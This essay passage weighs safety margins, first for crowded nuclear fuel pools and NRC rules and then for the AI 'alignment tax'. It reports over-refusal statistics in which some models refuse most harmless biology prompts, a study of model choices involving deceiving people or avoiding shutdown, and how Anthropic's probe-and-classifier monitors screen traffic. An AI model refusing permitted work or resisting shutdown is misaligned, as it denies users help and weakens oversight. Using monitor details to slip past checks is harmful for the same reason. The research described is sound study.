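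Smaller disturbances are informative too. Suppose the depot's records show that in 30 years the fuel rose half a metre into the three-metre margin sixty times, one metre into it ten times and two metres once. An engineer can see that the second metre prevented an overflow, and can make a cautious guess about the third. The engineer could learn much less from knowing only that there were no overflows in 30 years.

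This test works only if the worst events are larger versions of the ordinary ones. An engineer can't learn about tsunamis from daily tides. Heavy use also doesn't always mean that a margin is too small. If managers fill into the margin every Friday to save a delivery, they need to stop, and a bigger margin would only give them more to fill.

### Whether it could be rebuilt in time

One test is whether a margin, once reduced, can be restored in the time between a warning and the danger. A company that removes a fifth signature from a permit can put it back the next day. If a fuel depot's gauge starts to stick, the managers can sell some fuel and have an extra metre of empty space by the evening.

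Moving fuel out of the cooling pools would take far longer. Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC at the time, doubted that the industry could do it even in five years, given the number of cranes, crews and cask makers. In the staff's simulations, releases began between several hours and a little over two days after the earthquake, so there would be no time to thin out a pool once it had started to leak.

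People tend to underestimate how long a reserve takes to rebuild because they imagine being the only buyer. In 2020, for example, hospitals everywhere wanted masks in the same month. A quick rebuilding time is a good reason to cut one reserve before another, but a slow one doesn't make a reserve useful.

### What happens when somebody takes it away

Doctors have tried this with the heart tracing and blood tests that American and Canadian hospitals used to give patients routinely before cataract surgery. Schein and colleagues (2000) randomly assigned about 19,000 operations to two equal groups, one with routine tests and one with tests only if the patient had a new or worsening medical problem. Both groups had about 31 medical complications per 1,000 operations.

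Evidence of excess is rarely this clear, yet many doctors kept ordering the tests. In 2011, more than half of older Americans having cataract surgery under Medicare still had at least one of them in the month before surgery.

Trials are much less useful for assessing protection against rare disasters. Each group in the cataract trial had about 9,600 operations, so by the rule of 3/*n*, a complication that never occurred in one group could still strike one patient in 3,200. Some trials would also be too dangerous to run, such as removing the containment buildings from half the country's reactors. A trial can also end too soon to reveal the harm, because a plant that halves its maintenance may run well for several years. Trials make most sense where failures would be frequent, quick to appear and survivable, for example at one isolated tank with a basin around it to catch spills.

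### Who decides, and who bears the error

Moving some of the spent fuel from a crowded pool into casks would cost the operator about $50 million. If the pool caught fire and millions of people were displaced, the operator and its competitors would pay only part of the loss, because American law caps the industry's liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion. The NRC's staff, in one calculation, put the average damage at about $700 billion. An operator that considered only its own finances would therefore leave the pool crowded, even if the benefit to the country exceeded the cost of the casks.

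Other people have motives for wanting too much protection. Residents near a plant pay only a small part of the cost of the casks, through their electricity bills. Cask makers would sell another 10 to 15 casks per reactor. Regulators can expect to be blamed for a fire but not for wasting money.

Motives are a good guide to which figures to check first, but they can't show who is right. A company that would save $50 million by avoiding a rule may still be correct that the rule is wasteful.

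### Making regulators ask

The NRC's backfit rule is supposed to make the NRC ask these questions. A backfit is a change that the NRC imposes on a plant after approving its construction. In the 1980s the GAO, Congress's auditor, looked into complaints about backfits and found that the NRC needed a precise definition of the term and documented analysis showing that each backfit would substantially increase protection. The resulting rule, printed in full in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires a "substantial increase" in overall protection that justifies the costs.

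In 1987 a federal court struck down an early version of the NRC's cost test because it let the agency consider costs improperly (ELR, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, 1987). The NRC rewrote the test and now considers costs only for protection beyond the "adequate" level that the law requires. Its guidelines let staff skip the test when a change is necessary for adequate protection or merely makes a plant comply with existing rules. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered some plants to install more reliable vents on grounds of adequate protection, and ordered better water-level gauges for fuel pools under a special exemption.

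The backfit rule slows the growth of requirements but can't reverse it, because the rule applies when the NRC wants to add a requirement. An old requirement can stay without ever passing the rule's test, so somebody has to review the old ones separately.

The NRC (1997) reviewed its rule on station blackout, the loss of all mains and generator power at a plant. On average, plants had spent slightly less than $5,000 per person-rem averted, and the benefits, including avoided property damage, were worth slightly more than $5,000, so the rule roughly broke even. A few plants that had spent $5 million to $10 million raised the average cost, so most plants probably got a better return than the average. A better response to that result than scrapping the rule would have been to find out why those few plants had paid so much.

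Reviews have a mixed record of removing old rules. In 2007 the GAO looked at how several American agencies reviewed theirs. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while those the agencies chose to do led to changes more often. This may be because agencies choose to review rules they already doubt, and treat the required reviews as paperwork.

An expiry date puts more pressure on officials, because the rule disappears if they do nothing. In 2022 the British government proposed that thousands of laws inherited from the European Union should lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers decided to keep them. Officials could not review that many laws in time. In May 2023 the government dropped the general expiry date and instead listed about 600 laws for repeal, many of them already obsolete. Expiry dates seem better suited to single rules that a regulator writes in a hurry after an accident,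 with enough time before the rule expires to gather evidence.

### The 2014 decision on cooling pools

The NRC's staff first tested the crowded pools against the agency's safety goals, which limit the chance that people living near a plant will die from an accident. The pools passed easily, with a yearly risk of fatal cancer within ten miles that was less than 1% of the limit. But meeting the cancer goal is weak evidence that the risk is acceptable. People would leave after a fire, so few would receive a large dose, and the goals don't count lost homes. Von Hippel and Schoeppner calculated that the United States could have a major release every four years and still meet the cancer goal.

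The staff then compared costs and benefits for 31 pools at boiling-water reactors, the type at Fukushima. The NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013) gives a cost of $52 million per pool and a benefit of $7 million, or $73 million with the staff's high estimates. The commissioners voted 4 to 1 to accept the main estimate. On 23 May, *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2014) recorded that the NRC would not require the transfer or make further general studies of it.

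Von Hippel and Schoeppner objected that the staff's assumptions had made the benefit about ten times too small. The staff counted losses only within 50 miles of a plant. Yet in their own figures for one large release, 84% of the people who would have to move lived farther away than that. They also valued a person-rem at the old figure of $2,000, and discounted future benefits by 7% a year. In a side calculation, the staff had dropped the distance limit and used $4,000 per person-rem, which is where the $700 billion comes from. They put the chance of a fire at about 1 in 200,000 a year, and the reactors would have about 21 years left on average. Without discounting, the benefit per pool is then

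$700 billion × 1/200,000 × 21 ≈ $74 million

which is more than the casks would cost. The National Academies made the same changes for distance and dose but kept the 7% discount. The average benefit then rose from 13% of the cost to 80%, and exceeded the cost for pools that two reactors share and for four reactors then under construction. (Von Hippel sat on the committee that wrote the report, so it is not entirely independent support.)

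A year later, von Hippel and Schoeppner (2017), in *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool*, raised the estimate of the avoidable loss to about $2 trillion. They assumed that the government would relocate people from areas that reached the contamination level used after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that cleanup would take at least four years. The staff had assumed that nearly everyone could go home within a year.

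In *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* (2013), the NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found a large error in the opposite direction. The NRC staff had assumed that the hoses would always fail at a crowded pool but work 95% of the time at a thinned one. The committee called this unjustified because the same pumps would stand beside either pool. The next table shows how much depends on this assumption.

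| Loss avoided per fire | Hoses at a crowded pool | Benefit per pool, no discounting | Benefit per pool, 7% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | Always fail | $74 million | $38 million |
| $700 billion | Work 95% of the time | $4 million | $2 million |
| $2 trillion | Always fail | $210 million | $108 million |
| $2 trillion | Work 95% of the time | $11 million | $5 million |

*The casks cost about $50 million per pool. Each row uses a fire risk of 1 in 200,000 a year if the hoses fail, over 21 years.*

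If the hoses work 95% of the time, even a $2 trillion loss doesn't justify the casks. At that loss, the casks pay for themselves only if the hoses fail at least 24% of the time, or 46% with the discount. The staff's study of operators estimated the chance of failure for a moderate leak at between 15% and 75% during part of the refuelling period, and at 100% just before and after it. Small leaks give operators more time. The true failure rate could easily be above or below the break-even rate.

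The staff left out deliberate attacks, saying the NRC's security rules already deal with them. The National Academies found this inconsistent, because the hoses are also required and the staff had still allowed for their failure. Including attacks could make the casks worth buying. Suppose the loss is $2 trillion and the hoses work 95% of the time. Without discounting, the casks would be worth buying if a dangerous loss of water happened somewhere among the country's 94 pools about once every 450 years. The staff's figures imply one every 2,100 years. Nobody can rule out the higher rate from the record, and an attacker could choose the week when the fuel is hottest.

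The $2 trillion figure is also questionable, since much of it comes from moving people out of contaminated areas. Devanney, in *Yes we could have another Chernobyl*, agrees that such an evacuation would be a tragedy, but argues that the contamination level that would trigger it is far below the level at which any harm can be detected. The J-value studies of Chernobyl and Fukushima support a weaker version of this argument. If the government let more people stay, a fire would cost less and the casks would be harder to justify, so one excessive precaution can make another look necessary. But the NRC has to plan for what a future government would probably do, and Japan did move people at about that level.

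Moving the fuel has dangers of its own. Five members of the advisory committee said that a rushed transfer would mean more heavy lifts, more radiation for workers and less attention to running the reactors. A dropped cask can damage a pool, and the staff had not counted the extra lifts.

The NRC's refusal to order a transfer within five years seems defensible on these figures, though the case was much closer than $7 million against $52 million. Its decision to stop studying the matter is harder to defend, because cheaper options were available. Macfarlane, the lone dissenter, agreed to drop the five-year plan but wanted the staff to examine a slower transfer and other ways of arranging the fuel. When the staff simulated four cooler bundles around each hot one, a fire began after 40 hours and released 42% of the caesium. With eight, no caesium escaped in the 72 hours simulated. The commissioners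 told the staff to inform operators about the eight-bundle arrangement, which needs no new casks, but did not require it.

### When those who gain from cutting run the tests

The NRC staff's work on the transfer relied on a study by the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. This is hard to avoid, because utilities know what casks cost. But it means that utilities, which would save money if protection were cut, supply some of the figures used to decide whether to cut it.

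Utilities can also put pressure on the regulator. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who oversaw the NRC's funding, heard complaints from utilities and told the agency's chair that he intended to cut its budget by a third. He later wrote with satisfaction about the changes that followed. After Fukushima, the NRC's staff recommended requiring filters on the vents of certain reactors, but the industry's lobby group and the Republican majority on a House oversight committee objected. The commissioners rejected the requirement 3 to 2. The staff had admitted that the measurable benefits did not exceed the costs, so the vote could reflect the pressure or just a strict reading of the backfit rule.

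An analyst can also be cautious about some inputs and careless about others. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki defended the pool decision partly on the grounds that the staff had "purposefully skewed" their assumptions towards regulation. That was true of their assumptions about the hoses and the strength of the pools, but the 50-mile limit and the old dose value weakened the case for regulation. Nobody could tell from the total which set of assumptions had the larger effect. The National Academies committee had to ask for the damage estimates separately, because the staff had published them only after multiplying by the probability of a fire. A regulator can reduce this danger by publishing every input and by letting people who would suffer from an accident choose some of the alternatives to test.

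| Question | Sign of excess | Sign of necessity | When the sign is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the last unit buy? | It costs more than it saves, even if the loss is at the high end | It pays for itself, even if the loss is at the low end | When one disputed input reverses the result |
| Which failure does it stop? | Nobody can name one, or another safeguard stops the same failure | It stops a serious failure that nothing else would stop | When a single event could disable both safeguards |
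| Do people draw on it under stress? | People could have used it in an emergency and it made no difference | Bad days use up a large part of it | When the emergency it was built for has never happened |
| Could it be rebuilt in time? | Yes, within the warning period | No, it would take longer than the warning period | Always weak alone, because a slow thing to rebuild may still be useless |
| What happens in a trial without it? | Harm stays the same in a large trial | Harm rises | When the harm is rare or takes years to appear |
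| Who decides, and who bears the error? | Those who would suffer from an accident also want to drop it | Only those who would save money want to drop it | Always weak alone, because people with a motive can be right |
| What else do people cite? | A growing budget, complaints from staff, years without an accident | A past disaster, a legal requirement, a long list of documents | Nearly always |

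## The alignment tax: what making AI systems safe costs

The dispute over the cooling pools was about what the casks would prevent. Hardly anyone questioned that they would cost about $50 million per pool. With artificial intelligence (AI), both the benefits of protection and the resources it requires are uncertain, and the resources required can change quickly. The computation needed for one safeguard fell by more than 90% in about a year.

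Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people want, which includes teaching it not to help with harmful requests. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the extra cost, delay or loss of capability that comes from making a system safe. markovial's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's online reference work, describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to release an unsafe system. At the other extreme, making a system safe destroys everything useful about it, so people have to choose between an unsafe system and none at all. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between.

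In the fuel tank model, the alignment tax corresponds to *c*(*m*) + *b*(*m*), the direct cost of the margin plus the forgone benefit. It leaves out the expected loss that the margin prevents, so nobody can tell from the tax alone whether a safeguard is excessive. But a safeguard with a very small tax needs to prevent only very little harm to be worth having.

### Paying the tax or reducing it

The idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano popularised the term, according to *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*. Yudkowsky was thinking mainly about time. In 2017 he argued that a careful project to build an advanced AI would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. Among other comparisons, he guessed that real safety work adds more than 50% to the cost of hospital equipment, even without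 the extra cost of bureaucracy. Neither figure is based on measurement.

Christiano, who had helped develop ways of training AI from human feedback, took up the idea in a 2019 talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). He distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can pay it by accepting the extra cost and holding a system back until it is safe. Researchers can reduce it by finding safe methods that cost less or by focusing on the kinds of AI that are easiest to make safe. The better gauge at the fuel depot was a reduction of this kind.

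### Performance, development and delay

Around the start of 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in his essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task. Researchers usually measure it as a lower score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Leike preferred to ask how much extra computing the safer model needs to get back to its old performance, because a company can turn that into money. If the safer model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of the questions, it writes three extra answers on 10% of them and the tax is 30%. (Leike's essay puts this at 40%, but that includes the first answer, which the unsafe model would also have written.)

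Development taxes are the costs of the alignment work itself, such as researchers' time, computing, and wages for the people who rate a model's answers. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early aligned model, cost roughly 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Aligning a model ten times larger would have taken about the same effort, so this tax could become a smaller share of total development costs as models become more expensive. But Leike expected companies to spend more on aligning larger models because more was at stake.

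The third kind is the time between having a capable model and having one that is safe enough to release. A company loses sales every day it delays, much as a utility paid interest on an unfinished reactor. OpenAI spent about nine months on alignment training for GPT-3. By the time of the essay, it could reuse much of its data and code, and needed about three months to produce a good model. Leike warned against extrapolating from this because the methods of the time relied on people judging a model's answers. He expected those methods to fail once models did work that people struggle to judge.

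### The first measurements

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the performance tax formally. Let *J* be a model's average score on ordinary reasoning tasks. Safety training changes the score by *J*(after) − *J*(before), and the tax is the size of any fall:

tax = max(0, *J*(before) − *J*(after))

If a model scores 60 before safety training and 55 afterward, its alignment tax is 5 points. If its score instead rises to 62, the tax by this formula is zero, though Leike would call it a negative tax.

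Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first studied the alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Askell's team raised the possibility that aligned models would be weaker than raw ones, but the mild methods they tried did not harm their larger models.

OpenAI found a loss in performance while making InstructGPT, which it released in 2022. GPT-3 had learned only to continue a piece of text, and OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, using answers that people had written or ranked. The first version scored worse than GPT-3 on some tests of translation and question answering. OpenAI then mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back in, which recovered most of the loss.

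On average, users nevertheless preferred an aligned model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. For most customers, then, the alignment tax was well below zero. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, challenges the assumption that the tax can at best be zero.

InstructGPT is a favourable example, because most of its alignment training taught it to be helpful. Leike noted that the comparison left out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests. InstructGPT therefore does not show that a model can be taught to refuse without an alignment tax.

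### A large loss in reasoning models

The loss looked much worse in reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, s1.1-32B, safety training with 1,000 examples of harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples, one with a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a blunt refusal, and another, called SafeChain, with long reasoning about each question.

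They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked it 1,000 new harmful questions and counted how often it gave a harmful answer.

| Stage of training | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
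| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then blunt refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Or SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

*Scores are percentages of correct answers. Source: Huang and colleagues.*

Reasoning training made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. The blunt refusals almost eliminated the harmful answers, but lowered the model's score by 31 points, leaving it worse than before the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

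The average makes these figures look more precise than they are. AIME24 has only 30 questions but counts for a third of the score, so eight more wrong answers on it account for almost 9 of the 31 points lost. But the model also got far worse at MATH500, which has 500 questions, so the loss is real.

The trade-off seemed unavoidable to Huang and colleagues, at least when developers teach reasoning before safety. But the method was crude. The training took ten minutes on eight chips and used a thousand examples that contained almost no reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the model then did badly on problems that require a lot of it.

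Results from two other models also suggest that how much capability a model loses depends on the safety training method. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA, or two questions out of 198, which could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suspected the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what DeepSeek-32B would have written anyway. The safety gain was also modest, with harmful answers falling only from 51% to 42%. The third model, LIMO-32B, did worst with SafeChain. It lost 8 points on GPQA and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, which made the training an AI version of safety clutter.

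### Getting the same safety for less

Xie and colleagues tested the suspicion about style. They had a smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, restate each safety example in its own words. If a restatement ran on without finishing, or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original example instead. Then they trained the model in the usual way.

Training on the original blunt refusals lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks from 57.8 to 18.5. Training on the same refusals in the model's own words lowered it only to 48.7, so rewording removed more than three quarters of the tax. After training on the reworded refusals, 96.3% of the model's responses on three safety tests were safe, compared with 99.5% after the original training and 38.3% before any safety training. Rewording helped less with STAR-1, a more carefully written set of safety examples, where it raised the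 benchmark score from 40.7 to 44.1.

Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. They suggest that the model could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and that the training mostly activated this ability. If so, much of the damage in the earlier experiments may have come from unnecessary examples.

Sun and colleagues changed the training procedure instead. A model learns in small steps, each of which adjusts its parameters in some direction. Call the direction that most improves safety *s*, and the one that most improves reasoning *r*. When the two pull against each other (that is, when *s*·*r* is negative), the method replaces *s* with

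*s*′ = *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) × *r*

which removes the part of the safety step that would damage reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if *s* is (3, −1) and *r* is (0, 2), the corrected step is (3, 0). The model still moves 3 units towards safety, but no longer moves 1 unit away from good reasoning. The method also trains the model on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks alongside the safety examples.

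| DeepSeek model | Average before | Average after | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | 47.4 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 0 |
| 671 billion | 86.6 | 85.3 | 1.3 |

*The first three rows average five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The last uses one test of general knowledge. Source: Sun and colleagues.*

The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the safety tests rose from 44 to 93, so the small alignment tax came with a large gain in safety, at least on those tests.

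Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the tax, which goes a little too far. Their mathematical guarantee covers only very small steps and only the kinds of reasoning in the training data. An average can also hide losses like the 7-billion-parameter model's 6-point drop on one coding benchmark, because some of its other scores rose. More importantly, the "after" models had received extra training in reasoning that the "before" models had not. A fairer comparison would give both the same extra training. The safety training may have prevented some improvement, and the formula would not count that as a tax.

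The share of harmless test prompts that the 7-billion-parameter model refused also rose, from about 5% before the training to 22% after it. A reasoning score doesn't measure these needless refusals. Training the largest model took 1,024 chips, so spending more on development prevented some of the loss in performance.

A third approach intervenes during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Most safety training comes later. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well that made up about 1% of the text. They then had the models choose between two actions in a range of situations, where one action involved something like deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from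 40% to 6% on questions that none of the invented documents covered. Average performance across seven benchmarks dropped by at most 4 points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the training gave most of the benefit.

This is a different kind of safety from refusing harmful requests, and a model that chooses the right answer on a test may not behave well. All the models in these studies are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those newer models. But the results varied widely with the method used, from a 39-point loss to a small gain.

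### Different studies, different taxes

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of how researchers test language models and make them safe. They warn that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off. They think the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but doesn't support assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

The warning is a good one, because nobody can add up a fall in a mathematics score, a needless refusal and a bigger computing bill without deciding what each is worth. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists two more drawbacks. Aligned models tend to be worse at judging how likely their own answers are to be right, and they give less varied answers. A programmer might not mind the loss of variety, but a novelist looking for ideas might mind it more than the loss of a few points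 on AIME24.

That paper also gives a reason to doubt that every loss will disappear. It cites work suggesting that the standard way of training models with rewards pushes them towards a single type of answer, so that the loss of variety comes from the method itself. Better examples would not fix that, though a different method might.

### Anthropic's classifiers

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Because it works alongside the main model, a company can add one without retraining the model and can measure how much computing it uses. Anthropic developed classifiers mainly to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

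An early prototype protected well but refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025) describes an improved version. It added 23.7% to the computing required and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance.

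Anthropic introduced the next version in January 2026, and it added only about 1% to the cost of computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how. The company first replaced its separate screens for questions and answers with a single classifier that reads both together. This worked better because an answer may look innocent until it is read with the question. But it added 50% to the computing cost, twice as much as the separate screens had.

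Anthropic then stopped running the computationally intensive classifier on every exchange. Claude produces many intermediate numbers as it works on an answer. In the new system, a very simple classifier called a probe checks these numbers for patterns typical of harmful exchanges. Because Claude has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to block them.

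If the probe sends on a share *f* of the traffic, the total cost is roughly

cost of the probe + *f* × cost of the stronger classifier

Suppose the stronger classifier would add 50% if it read every exchange. The probe can then send it at most 2% of exchanges if the total is to stay within 1%.

The two stages also reduce needless refusals. A classifier working alone needs a high threshold for blocking, because every false positive annoys a user. The probe can flag harmless exchanges more freely, because its false positives only lead to a second check. If it flags 2,000 of 100,000 harmless exchanges and the stronger classifier clears all but 50, then 1,950 of the flagged exchanges continue without the user noticing, and the refusal rate is 0.05%. Anthropic reported that rate for harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the new system also protected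 better than the old one, so the drop in refusals did not come from a smaller safety margin.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and they come from more than one model. The company calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a smaller, cheaper model. The 1% also leaves out what Anthropic spent on about a year of research. But the fall from 23.7% to 1% is far too large for these details to explain.

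For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the 2025 classifiers would have cost $237 million a year and the 2026 ones $10 million. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, and ignoring refusals, the number of expected deaths the classifiers must prevent each year to justify their cost falls from about 17 to about 0.7. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of preventing a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people would therefore justify the 2026 classifiers, because it amounts to one expected death prevented a year.

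### What a high tax or a low one implies

A high alignment tax is a good reason to look for a better method before deciding that the aim was too ambitious. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers were expensive because of their method, and the company later got more protection at a twentieth of the price. Someone who saw only the 2025 figures could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic should screen less, because a year of weapons screening wasn't worth $237 million if it prevented, say, five expected deaths. The same caution applies to the 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues reported.

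This argument has a limit, because a company has to choose among the methods it has now. The prototype classifiers were too expensive, and the hope of a cheaper version would not have made them worth running. A critic who says a safeguard costs too much today may be right, even if it costs very little next year.

A small tax is stronger evidence, and it counts against the charge of overprotection. If AI safety measures crippled useful products, the tax should be large, but for these classifiers it is about 1% of computing and one harmless query in 2,000. Other safeguards may have a much larger tax. A small tax also doesn't show that a safeguard works, and LIMO-32B would have been a poor trade even if its tax had been half as large.

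The size of the tax also depends on what the safer model is compared with. Anthropic's safety policy allows it to release sufficiently capable models only if it can reduce their risks to an acceptable level. If the company follows that policy, the alternative to releasing a model with classifiers is not releasing it yet, so the classifiers let customers use the model sooner.

### Why companies may not pay even a small tax

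Leike thought that a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that ruled out some legitimate uses. Two rivals with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. Leike acknowledged that the products differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the restrictions were to blame.

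The same tax matters much less when nobody is competing for customers. Leike's example was using AI systems to do alignment research. If that work cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% would raise the figure only to 11%.

A company may also decline a cheap safeguard because other people would suffer most of the harm, like the fuel depot operator that counted only its own losses.

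Making safety cheaper could do harm in this situation. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 million and cause $1 billion of expected harm, a fifth of which the developer would bear. The developer would lose $100 million overall by releasing it, so it holds the system back. Then a cheap safeguard cuts the expected harm to $400 million. The developer's share falls to $80 million, so it releases the system, and everyone else bears the other $320 million. Making the system safer still, or making the developer liable for the whole loss, would avoid this outcome.

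A rule that applies to every company would remove the competitive disadvantage of the alignment tax, but it could also start a regulatory ratchet. If a government had required the classifiers of early 2025 by name, companies might still be using 23.7% more compute to run their models with them. A rule that specified the level of protection but not the method would have let companies switch to the more efficient version as soon as it existed.

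## Over-refusal: when AI systems block harmless requests

Over-refusal occurs when an AI system refuses a request that it could safely have answered. It is a false positive, like turning down a drug that works, and people lose a benefit as a result, such as an analysis that a biologist never gets. The opposite error, a false negative, is an answer that helps somebody do harm. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced in January 2026 added only about 1% to its computing costs, but a user whose harmless request they block may lose a whole day's work.

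### Where refusals come from

A refusal can come from the model or from a separate safety classifier. In safety training, a model learns whatever the harmful examples have in common, including their vocabulary as well as their danger. If most examples that mention viruses are about weapons, a student's question about how viruses copy themselves will resemble those examples a little.

A classifier learns from examples sorted into allowed and blocked. It gives each request or answer a score and blocks those above a threshold the company chooses. It has to be fast because it runs on all traffic. It may check a request before the main model has opened any attached files, in which case it has little information beyond the wording.

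Two tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) show how the wording of a request can mislead about its risk. In one, a user asks for small proteins that stick to a toxin from cobra venom, which sounds dangerous but is how a researcher might start developing an antivenom. In the other, a user asks for advice on producing the protein described in an attached file, which sounds like ordinary laboratory work, but the protein is a toxin.

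Researchers first measured over-refusal with questions that only sounded harmful. XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, has 250 safe questions, including how to "kill" (stop) a running Python program. A later test, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) report in *RefusalBench* that among the 32 models tested on OR-Bench, the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Biology questions are harder to judge than those in these early tests, because the alarming word often names something dangerous, and the person asking may be looking for a cure.

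### Refusing more without discriminating better

Weidener and colleagues built a test of 141 prompts, grouped in 47 sets of three. Each set covers the same kind of work on three proteins that pose different levels of danger. One is a human protein with no known security risk, such as a common target of cancer drugs. Another comes from a dangerous microbe, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The third is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The researchers call this last group "dual-use" because the work could serve good or harmful ends.

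In a May 2026 test, 19 models each received every prompt five times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

Kimi K2.6 might therefore look like the safest model. To check, we need to know whether it refuses the right requests, which is what Youden's *J* measures:

*J* = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

For refusals, the true-positive rate is the share of dangerous requests that a system refuses, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it refuses. Suppose two systems each receive 100 dangerous and 100 harmless requests. One refuses 95 of the dangerous requests and 90 of the harmless ones, so its *J* is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The other refuses 80 of the dangerous requests and 5 of the harmless ones, so its *J* is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The first system refuses more than twice as many requests but barely distinguishes dangerous requests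 from harmless ones. A system that refused or answered every request would have a *J* of 0.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused | *J* (dual-use) | *J* (openly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
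| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

*Seven of the 19 models. Source: Weidener and colleagues.*

Kimi K2.6 turns out to refuse nearly everything. Grok 4.20 discriminates best, though six models refuse more often.

A model that answers the prompts in the dual-use column hasn't clearly made a mistake, because they all have a legitimate research purpose. One is about designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of a treatment. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim and no medical or defensive purpose. Measured against those, Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from among the weaker models to nearly the best. A reported *J* therefore means little unless we know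 which requests counted as dangerous.

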